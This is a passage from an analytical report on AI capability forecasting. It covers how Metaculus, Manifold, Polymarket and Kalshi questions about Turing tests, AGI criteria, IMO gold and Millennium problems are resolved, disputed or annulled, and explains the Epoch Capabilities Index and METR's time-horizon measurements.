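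A five-minute pass doesn't show how a model would do under those rules, because a persona that holds up through small talk may not survive two hours with someone looking for contradictions. Forecasters have been divided on whether an AI will pass in time. When Manifold's market opened, its creator cited a Metaculus forecast of about 88% that an AI would pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030. In November 2025, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* appeared alongside two markets on the same outcome, priced at 52% and 55%. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of May 2029, close enough to the deadline to leave the outcome uncertain too.

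The main attraction of a Turing test is that its questions can't leak, because judges make them up as they go. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* argues that any fixed set of problems covers only a small part of intelligence, while a judge can probe wherever they like. It also argues that fooling people is the wrong target. It proposes that judges set work tasks they haven't revealed in advance, so that they can still probe freely without requiring the AI to impersonate anyone.

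Requiring an AI to impersonate a human is a problem for a forecasting question. A judge can identify most commercial chatbots by asking for help with a chemical weapon, because they respond with a lecture. A company would have to build a version that hides that it is an AI, and there isn't much money in that. An AI system could therefore be far more capable than GPT-4.5 and never pass, because nobody prepared it for the test.

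### The stronger list

On August 23, 2020, Metaculus opened a more demanding version, now called *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of its criteria. This version also requires a single system to meet four conditions, but it keeps only the Turing test from the easier version and makes it harder.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
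|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Loebner silver type, in text | Two hours, with expert-style probing, images and audio |
| Knowledge or reasoning | 90% on Winograd problems | 90% average on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects |
| Technical skill | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | 90% on interview-level problems from APPS, a coding benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Acting in an environment | Explore an Atari game | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari with a robot |

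Someone must have revised these criteria after forecasting began, because the MMLU paper came out in September 2020, APPS came out in 2021, and the model car is "circa-2021". The revision made vague requirements easier to check, but the early and late medians may not be forecasts of quite the same thing.

Some of the new tests have become outdated faster than others. Leading models passed 90% on MMLU in 2024, and developers have largely replaced APPS with newer coding benchmarks. Assembling the model car is the most durable of the four tests, because a system can't do it with memorised answers alone. It is also the most awkward to run, because it takes a robot, a kit and a person's time. The criteria accept an equivalent kit, which will help if this one becomes hard to find.

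The Turing condition requires a system that can "reliably" pass, but a single demonstration is enough to meet it, so a system could qualify with one lucky pass among many attempts. Metaculus administrators have to judge whether the test was well designed, which gives some protection against this, but they would also need to know about the failed attempts.

### Why the forecast date kept moving

The median forecast for the weak question has moved by more than two decades. The Decoder reports that it was around 2050 in early 2020, when there were about 20 forecasters, and October 2042 roughly a year before the article. Soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, it was January 2026. That month passed without the question resolving, and the median moved later while models improved quickly in 2025 and early 2026.

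| Reading | Weak question's median | Months away | Strong question's median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | 32 | – | Metaculus |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | 20 | – | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 22 | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | 25 | September 2032 | Metaculus, Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
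| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | 11–14 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

General pessimism about AI doesn't explain the drift very well. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the weak median moved eight months later, but the strong median moved four months earlier. Forecasters who had become more pessimistic about AI progress should have moved both dates later.

The "months away" column suggests a simpler explanation, that forecasters see a constant chance of resolution. From July 2025 to June 2026, the median date stayed about two years ahead. If the chance is 29% in each coming year, the median wait is always about two years, however long the question has been open.

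But a constant chance is odd when models are improving so fast. It makes more sense if the main obstacle is getting someone to run the tests and report the results, because a better model does little to change that. One trader on the Manifold market about "weak AGI" was betting on NO "because of 'Montezuma's revenge' and 'unified system' requirements". That market was supposed to depend on whether industry experts agreed, so the trader seems to have expected Metaculus' detailed requirements to matter even there.

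The game probably wasn't responsible for the whole delay. In May 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), on learning the game in under 30 minutes, had a median of January 2026. That was a year earlier than the weak question's median in June, even though 30 minutes is a far stricter limit than 100 hours. The two medians don't strictly conflict, because a specialised program could settle the game question and only 61 people had forecast it, but they suggest that forecasters saw the one-system rule or the Turing test as a further obstacle.

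Many forecasters may also be answering the question's headline rather than its four tests. In October 2025, the top five "key factors" on the weak question's page included a war over Taiwan, delays to power grids and a joke about an AI attending art school in Vienna. None of the five mentioned any of the tests. This is only a hint, because the users who vote on such lists aren't necessarily the ones who forecast carefully.

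Then both medians fell sharply in the second half of 2026, the weak one by more than nine months and the strong one by more than two years. An Atari game and a model car have little in common, so the two drops probably share a cause. Perhaps forecasters raised their estimate of AI's general abilities, which would affect their forecasts for every test in both lists. If so, doubts about capability had been delaying the forecast dates more than the steady two-year wait suggests. A reader who wants to know when AI will have the abilities needs to distinguish those doubts from doubts about who will run the tests, and the medians combine the two.

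### Does passing the whole list show generality?

The case for using a list rests on three premises:

1. Each test requires an ability that people use their general intelligence for.
2. The tests are so different that no single trick would pass them all.
3. One system passes them all without special preparation for each.

If all three hold, the best explanation of a pass is some broad ability, and the system should do well on many tasks that aren't on the list.

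Combining tests can make the evidence much stronger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is general. A general system would pass each of four tests with probability 0.9, and a narrow one with probability 0.3. If the results are independent for each kind of system, a narrow system passes all four with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, compared with 66% for a general system. Passing all four tests then raises the reader's estimate that the system is general from 10% to 90%.

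This result depends on the second and third premises. If one skill, such as recalling text from the web, is enough to pass all four tests, they amount to a single test, and passing them raises belief only to 25%. If the developer has prepared the system for each test, so that a narrow system passes each with probability 0.8, belief rises only to 15%. The one-system rule doesn't prevent this, because it excludes a bundle of four separate programs but still allows a single model trained specifically for each test. The list has been public since 2020, so a company that wanted the publicity could train for it.

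So far there is little sign that any company has bothered, which points to the opposite problem, that a test may go unpassed because nobody runs it. AI meets the full definition only when it passes the last remaining test. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of three tests by 2027 and a 40% chance of passing the fourth, its chance of passing all four can't exceed 40%, and the other three tests have little effect on the result. The fourth test may be last because it is hard, or because the people who used to run it have stopped. In the example above, if there is only a 20% chance that anyone runs the full list, a reader who sees no YES should lower their belief only from 10% to 9%, compared with 4% if someone were certain to run it.

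The first premise is weaker than it looked in 2020. People use general intelligence for conversation, common sense, school mathematics and games, but every test on the list is short or self-contained. No test requires a system to keep a project going for weeks or learn a job from colleagues. Alvin Ånestrand makes a similar point about the stronger list in a post that Longterm Wiki summarises, warning that a system could pass every test and still be unable to act independently enough to replace human workers. In a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the Metaculus question would fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI.

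The stronger list can also be too strict. An AI system that did all the world's office work but couldn't steer a robot arm would fail the model Ferrari test. That is fair if "general" includes manual work, but for someone who wants to know when AI will transform office work, the question could stay open for years after the answer was obvious.

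## Disputed, ambiguous and annulled resolutions

When a question's wording doesn't fit what happened, someone has to choose between YES, NO and no answer. Forecasters who lose points or money because of that choice often object, and their chance of changing it depends on the platform.

### Who has the last word

On Metaculus, forecasters dispute a resolution by tagging the administrators in a comment. Metaculus demands stronger evidence of a problem with the wording if nobody mentioned it while the question was open. Administrators can reverse a mistaken resolution. Under its contest rules, however, Metaculus decides outcomes "at its sole discretion", and a reversal after it has announced the winners normally doesn't change the prizes.

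Under Manifold's guidance for moderators, a market creator's decision stands if it is defensible, "even if poorly". Moderators correct it only if everyone agrees that it contradicts the criteria. If the creator has disappeared and the criteria allow two readings, three moderators must agree on one. Otherwise they resolve the market "N/A", which cancels the bets.

Resolving a market as N/A cancels it and takes back profits that traders may already have cashed out. For that reason, Manifold announced that creators could typically no longer choose N/A. Readers discussed the change on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. A commenter on Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* preferred paying out at a probability. If moderators thought there was a 70% chance that an absent creator would have chosen YES, each YES share would pay 70% of its full value.

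A challenger on Polymarket must put up money to match the proposer's bond. After a second challenge, traders argue their case in a chat forum for a day or two before holders of the UMA token vote. A disputed market takes four to six days to settle, according to Polymarket. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so each voter has a reason to predict what the others will choose. The true answer is usually the easiest to converge on, but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a case where this failed. Traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the US pushed for a YES resolution while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended NO with two minutes left, saw that it was too late to change the result, and switched to YES.

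Voters almost always follow Polymarket's recommendations, so it has more influence than its formal procedure suggests. It has also sometimes refunded the losing side without changing the official result, as Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA* explains.

Kalshi's own staff decide how its markets resolve. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports that a committee of the company's board can make a binding decision in a dispute, and that there is no independent appeal. If Kalshi considers an outcome impossible to determine, it can settle the market at the last traded price, so payouts depend on what traders believed rather than what happened. Public complaints sometimes seem to get payouts corrected. *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* comes from a writer who posted about wrong payouts on some football markets. The story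 went viral, and Kalshi then corrected the payouts.

### How often questions fail

FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* also gives the annulment rate of roughly 8% that Bosse and colleagues reported for Metaculus. FutureSearch is the forecasting company behind their study, so the two sources count as one estimate. The rate covers all subjects, and nobody seems to have published a separate one for AI questions.

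FutureSearch also estimates that about 4% of its own automatically written questions were faulty, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. Those questions ran for three months at most, but AI questions often run for years, which leaves more time for a source to vanish or a test to change. If 4% of the surviving questions failed each quarter, 56% would have failed after five years. That is probably too pessimistic, since many faults are there from the start and show up early. Still, more than 8% of long-running capability questions probably fail.

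Short questions about everyday tasks can fail too. One reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that a favourite question from its 2025 forecasting contest, about an AI placing a Starbucks order, had been annulled.

### The AI that was to out-forecast Metaculus

Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts* opened in April 2021 and could have stayed open until the end of 2299. An early median forecast was 2031, with a quarter of the probability before 2026 and a quarter after 2043. When Metaculus annulled the question, 185 people had made forecasts and the median was August 2032.

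The question's page shows the result without a reason, and no explanation has turned up elsewhere. If the administrators gave one, it is probably among the page's 97 comments. One guess is that the question depended on a measure that Metaculus later changed or retired, which would have made it hard to settle. Metaculus has changed its scoring system since the site's early days, and in November 2024 it retired the "Metaculus Prediction", a weighted forecast that was slightly more accurate than the ordinary community forecast.

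The title alone allows several readings. "Better than humans" could mean better than a typical user, better than the best users, or better than the community forecast, which is often more accurate than any single person. It is also unclear whether the AI may look at the community forecast first. The creator of a similar market, Manifold's *By which years will AI be shown to have a better log*, decided that it may not. Copying the forecast is an easy way to score well. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A trader on the Manifold market also pointed out that people use AI to make their own forecasts. The human crowd therefore improves as AI does, and an AI could beat every unaided person and still trail the crowd.

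AI forecasters appear to have passed these bars at different times. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median superforecaster on the preliminary table of ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting ability. Three had fallen back below that median by mid-April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. That table covers only questions about standard data series, such as interest rates and temperatures. On questions taken from forecasting platforms, superforecasters still led by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50.

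Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells human forecasts, but its objection to the comparison is sound. The superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and the machines answered different ones later, so the ranking relies on an adjustment for difficulty. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) also found Metaculus' professional forecasters ahead of individual bots as of May. The machines had caught up by November. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on standard questions, both on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament.

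A resolver could therefore have argued for several dates in 2026, or an earlier one if the standard was the typical user. All are about six years or more before the final median forecast, but that error didn't affect anyone's score because the question was annulled.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that a language model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Both models solved five of the six problems, and 35 was the threshold for a gold medal. Forecasters had been betting for years on whether an AI would reach gold, and the differences between the rules of those bets now mattered.

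The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade each of its proofs until they agreed. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand. He pointed out that students who would struggle to win bronze might reliably win gold if they had several days per problem, or if a team leader submitted only the best of six attempts. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) calls these objections valid but mostly trusts OpenAI's score, because OpenAI published its proofs and someone would probably have spotted a mistake that would have lost marks.

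Time limits and formal proofs had already caused trouble in 2024, when Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard. Willison recounts that people first translated the problems into a formal mathematical language, and that the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* allowed formal or ordinary language but applied the human time limit. It also required a report within a month of the contest, to reduce the risk that solutions would leak into training data. Both companies' results appear to meet those terms. A trader objected that a developer could try many versions of a system after seeing the problems, and that outsiders couldn't check. The market's creator accepted the risk because a rule strict enough to remove it would also have excluded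 most unreleased models.

The rule on public availability led to a dispute. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that people outside the developer had been able to use the model before the contest. Its creator resolved it NO on July 29, citing an independent test in which no public model came close to gold. A trader replied with a new paper in which researchers had got good solutions from a public model. The creator rejected this evidence because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He argued that anyone who knows the answers can steer a model towards them, even unintentionally. He promised that if the same prompts also earned those models gold or close to it at the 2026 Olympiad, he would pay YES bettors double what they would have won.

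Polymarket users traded about $1 million on whether "any AI gets a gold medal" in the Olympiad by the end of 2025. The rules, which Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* reproduces, named the organisers of the IMO Grand Challenge and of the AIMO Prize as sources. Both run their own competitions for AI. The Grand Challenge called for an open-source system, but neither Google nor OpenAI had released its model. In the last trades that Struct lists, a NO share cost 99.9 cents.

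| What the question required | What happened |
|---|---|
| An AI wins gold before the end of 2025 | YES |
| The same, with two AI competitions as the source | NO at 99.9 cents in the last listed trades |
| A model that outsiders could use before the contest | NO |
| An open-source AI wins gold, whenever that happens | Still open in August 2025 |

The YES in the first row comes from Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, and the open-source question is Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). These outcomes don't contradict each other, because the questions differ. But someone who read only the titles would have seen the same event counted as a success in one place and as a near-certain failure in another.

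Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had a bet on the Olympiad that depended less on rules. In 2022 Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. If their estimates were exactly 8% and 16%, a gold would double the odds that Yudkowsky was the better guide, a gain of one "bit" of credibility. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Yudkowsky had called the Grand Challenge's open-source rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said he was forecasting whether the technical capability would exist. According to a trader on Manifold, Christiano said he would concede whether or not the proofs were formal. The cash-prize version of the market nevertheless closed early, and a commenter explained that the criteria weren't good enough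 for a market with cash prizes.

Even this bet had a mixed result. Christiano was wrong about the medal, but he had thought it even less likely that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth. He gave that a chance below 4%, and neither model solved it.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about AI, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The third problem was also unusually easy. More than 15% of contestants solved it, the highest share for a third problem in ten years. If it had been as hard as usual, the same models might have missed gold and all of these markets could have resolved NO.

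### Solving a Millennium Prize problem

In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Todd reported that by October, AI seemed to have solved one. Alexander lists the forecast among the forecasters' underestimates of AI.

Whether that makes the 5% a bad forecast depends on which date counts. A proof checker can accept a proof within hours of its discovery. Mathematicians then have to confirm that the formal statement matches the famous problem, and a journal has to review the work. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before considering an award. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first of the seven problems to be solved, in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010.

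If a question counts the discovery, the answer for 2026 is YES and a 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible. If it counts publication or the prize, the answer is NO and the same forecast scores 0.0025, almost perfect.

Metaculus requires publication to resolve one of its questions, which is listed beside its *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). Forecasters predict when an AI system, "operating independently", will settle a Millennium problem and have the result published after peer review. This protects the question from false alarms, but it also means the question measures the speed of journals along with the ability of AI. Peer review also doesn't establish that the AI worked independently, because referees check whether a proof is right and have no particular reason to ask who chose the approach, how many attempts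 failed, or how much a mathematician repaired by hand.

Partial results raise another difficulty. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, for example, concerns a whole family of equations, and mathematicians proved parts of it for some of them long ago. An AI that extended those proofs to most of the family would have done something remarkable without solving the problem. That should not count under the Metaculus wording, but traders in a market titled "Will AI crack a Millennium problem?" could easily disagree about whether it did, and both sides would be able to quote news reports. A question writer could cover partial results in one sentence, but would have to think of doing so before such a result exists.

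### Letter against purpose

The main argument for resolving questions by their exact wording is that forecasters need to know in advance what they are forecasting. For example, Polymarket's question about whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit left the meaning of "suit" to judgement, and traders bet more than $100 million on it over several months. The voters who resolved it had to weigh their own earlier rulings against newspapers that had started to call his jacket a suit, and they changed sides several times before settling on NO.

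Resolvers can also be biased, because they learn the facts before choosing how to read the question and may know who gains from each reading. On AI questions, many also have strong views about how fast the field is moving. Someone who expects rapid progress could sincerely judge a question's purpose fulfilled a year before a sceptic would. A fixed text leaves both of them less room for interpretation.

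It doesn't remove their discretion, though. The creator of the public-availability market followed his own rules closely and still had to decide when a prompt becomes a hint. A literal reading can also produce an answer known to be wrong. Kalshi once settled a market on the Oscars' television audience using preliminary figures, because its rules referred to the first report by a major news source. It kept that result after the source published higher figures the next day.

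Those who favour resolving questions by their purpose care mostly about people who read forecasts without making them. Few readers check the rules before they repeat a probability, and a price of 0.1% for "AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025" would badly mislead anyone who thought the question was about mathematics. Alexander complains that prediction platforms are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". The usual reply is that readers should check the rules and that a badly worded question needs a better-worded successor. This is fair to traders, who have money at stake and every reason to read carefully, but it does little for a policymaker who saw the number in a newspaper.

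A common compromise is to resolve a question by its purpose only when its wording is ambiguous. This works well for gaps in the rules, such as when a test comes out in a new edition. But people often disagree about whether the wording is clear. Under one sentence of Polymarket's Olympiad rules, the market would resolve YES if any AI got gold, while another sentence listed the two competitions as the source. A trader who stressed the first sentence would call the purpose obvious, but one who stressed the second would think the rules needed no interpretation.

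No one can write rules that foresee every case, but disputes are rarer than the anecdotes suggest. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, most of them without trouble. But many of those markets are about sport, where the rules are well established and the result is known the same day. Capability questions have neither advantage, and people ask them mainly for the information, so the purpose of the question deserves more weight there. A resolver can respect both purpose and wording by scoring the question as written and stating separately whether the capability seems to have arrived.

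### How annulment can flatter a track record

Leaving annulled capability questions unscored may make a track record misleading, because fast progress is one of the things that gets these questions annulled. It saturates tests, leads developers to rewrite their definitions, and produces systems that the question's writer never imagined. If questions were annulled at random, leaving them unscored would make the track record smaller but not misleading.

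Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance to each of 100 AI milestones, and 40 of them happen. Their forecasts were much too low, and their average Brier score is 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The table shows how their record changes if some questions drop out.

| Annulled questions | Questions scored | Share resolving YES | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
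| None | 100 | 40% | 0.28 |
| 8, at random | 92 | about 40% | about 0.28 |
| 8, all of which would have been YES | 92 | 35% | 0.249 |
| 20 that would have been YES and 3 NO | 77 | 26% | 0.196 |

An annulment rate of only 8% moves the forecasters from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better. In the last row, half of the surprises have been annulled, and forecasts of 20% seem to come true 26% of the time, which most people would call good calibration. This can happen without anyone cheating, and each annulment could be fair to the forecasters on that question.

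It is not known whether real records are distorted this much. The annulled question about AI forecasters fits the pattern, and the question about OpenAI's CBRN rating would also fit if the organisers of the AI Digest survey had kept to their first decision to call it ambiguous. Questions can also fail for reasons unrelated to fast progress, such as the end of the Loebner Prize. Some surprises stay in the record but are scored the wrong way. If the Polymarket market on the Olympiad settled as its last prices implied, traders who had doubted that AI could reach gold were paid as if they had been right.

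Published reviews cover only the questions that resolved, so they don't settle the matter. A review on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes Metaculus's analysis of all 152 of its resolved AI questions, which found the forecasts significantly better than chance. If 8% of questions were annulled, the analysis would have left out about another 13.

Anyone who publishes a track record could show how much the annulled questions matter by scoring them first as NO and then as YES. In the third row of the table, the average over all 100 questions would be 0.23 if the eight annulled ones had resolved NO and 0.28 if they had resolved YES. The forecasters' apparent edge over guessing therefore depends on how those eight questions would have resolved.

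## Capability indices and time horizons

A question that depends on a list of tests can stay open for years if nobody runs one of them. A *capability index* avoids this by estimating a single number for each model from many benchmarks, so no one benchmark decides the result and new ones can be added as old ones saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a public example. METR's time horizon instead measures a model by how long the tasks it can do would take a skilled person. Neither scale has a maximum, which makes both attractive for questions that have to last until 2030.

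### The model behind the index

The index starts from the logistic curve that links ability and difficulty to test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply it to whole benchmarks and add a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own slope, which determines how quickly scores rise around the point where ability equals difficulty. The slope is steep if the benchmark's items are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

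Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and the same increase takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI is better at separating two models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML stays useful over a much wider range.

A program estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that come closest to reproducing the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. They gave the program no release dates or information about computing power, so any rise in the estimated abilities over time comes from the scores alone.

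The scale has no natural zero or unit. If someone adds 10 to every ability and every difficulty, all the expected scores stay the same. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. An index value of 160 means nothing by itself, but Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. Forecasters can use these curves to see which benchmark scores a predicted index value corresponds to.

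### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose developers tested an old model, A, only on the invented Contract Review Exam, and a new model, C, only on a harder successor. They tested model B on both.

| Model | Old exam | New exam | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not tested | −1 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

The last column assumes that the old exam has a difficulty of 0 and that both exams have a slope of 1. A model that scores s on an exam is then ln(s/(1 − s)) units above that exam's difficulty. A scored 27% on the old exam, which puts it at −1, and B scored 88%, which puts it at 2. B's 27% on the new exam puts it one unit below that exam's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. C's 73% on the new exam puts it one unit above, at 4. C is therefore five units better than A, although they have no exam in common. The fitted curve also predicts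 the missing scores, about 2% for A on the new exam and about 98% for C on the old one.

The comparison relies on B as the only model that took both exams, and it depends on the assumed slope. If the new exam's slope were 2, the same scores would give it a difficulty of 2.5 and put C at 3, halving C's lead over B. B's scores alone can't determine the slope, but adding a second model that took both exams could. For example, a model with an ability of 3 on the old exam would score 50% on the new one if the slope is 1, and 73% if it is 2.

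This is why the index needs a lot of overlap between the benchmarks that different models are tested on. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling provide little information about a model's capability. The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale because few models do well on them at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

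### What one number captures

The single scale fits the scores fairly well. It explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Part of that fit is easy to achieve because the data run from the first GPT-4 and earlier models to GPT-5, and nearly every score rose over that period. A single scale would probably explain a good deal less of the variation among models released in the same month.

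The misses differ by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham, who found that two dimensions account for most of the variation. The first roughly corresponds to the index. The second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

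It is less clear why a single dimension explains so much of the variation in benchmark scores. Epoch AI offers two possible explanations in its list of questions for benchmarks. AI ability may have a general factor, something like IQ in people. Or AI companies may work on many subjects at once, for instance by buying training data for each, so that scores improve together even without a general factor.

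The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If there is a general factor, a rise in the index is good evidence about tasks that no benchmark covers. If companies are improving each subject separately, the rise is good evidence only about those subjects, and the correlation could break down once companies change priorities. We can't tell which explanation is right from the fit, because both predict it.

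The index also leaves out price and speed, and it has the faults of its benchmarks, including wrong answer keys and unrealistic tasks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. An average over coding and mathematics would be a poor measure for a question about when AI will do radiologists' work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

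METR introduced its scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to give scores a meaning people can picture. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the resulting chart has circulated widely among researchers, engineers and businesspeople, often as evidence that AI may soon replace much office work.

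The measurement begins with people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

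P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(slope × log₂(task length / horizon)))

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithm is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. Because the curve uses the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty.

The curve also gives horizons at other success rates. At 80% success, e^(slope × log₂(task length / 50% horizon)) equals 0.25, so the exponent is −1.386. Assuming a slope of 0.6, the logarithm is −2.31, which makes the 80% horizon 2^−2.31, or about a fifth, of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours. With a slope of 1, it would be about 4.6 hours.

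The same formula with a slope of 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of less than four minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort it badly. Someone who needs an AI system to be right nearly every time therefore can't learn much from the headline number. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, as the formula implies if the slope stays about the same from model to model.

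A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's task times are those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an experienced employee might do the same work much faster.

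### The first task suite runs out

A model's time horizon can be measured only if the suite has enough tasks that the model often fails. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The larger suite was soon too small to give a precise estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

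Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The task length at which its success rate falls to 50% was therefore near the edge of the data, and different results on a few tasks would have changed it a lot. METR had also only estimated the human time for many of the longest tasks, because nobody had been timed doing them.

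The interval covers a factor of 12, or about 3.6 doublings. That is more than a year of progress, even at the fastest pace METR has since estimated. A few lucky or unlucky runs could have settled a question about whether a model would reach 24 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

Cotra doubts that longer tasks would fix this for good. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, but a project that takes one person a month usually divides into parts, and teams routinely divide year-long projects. If an AI system could reliably do 80-hour tasks, AI managers might be able to break up a project of any size and delegate the parts. The time horizon would then stop meaning much. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.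 Still, the possibility is a reason to be wary of a forecasting question with a threshold of 1,000 hours, since it isn't obvious what a 1,000-hour task would be.

### The update of November 2026

METR responded with a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months would mean doubling every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than the reported trend, but the two endpoints come from different task suites, and a fitted trend needn't pass through either.

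The update makes Cotra's forecasts harder to score. In January 2026, her median for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Judged by the published number, her January forecast looks very good and her March guess far too high. But her March guess was about tasks like those in the old suite. If the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length, a model could have a horizon of 27 hours on one suite and 100 on the other. If a forecasting question had specified only "METR's time horizon", the resolver would have had to decide which suite to use.

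Results were weaker where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

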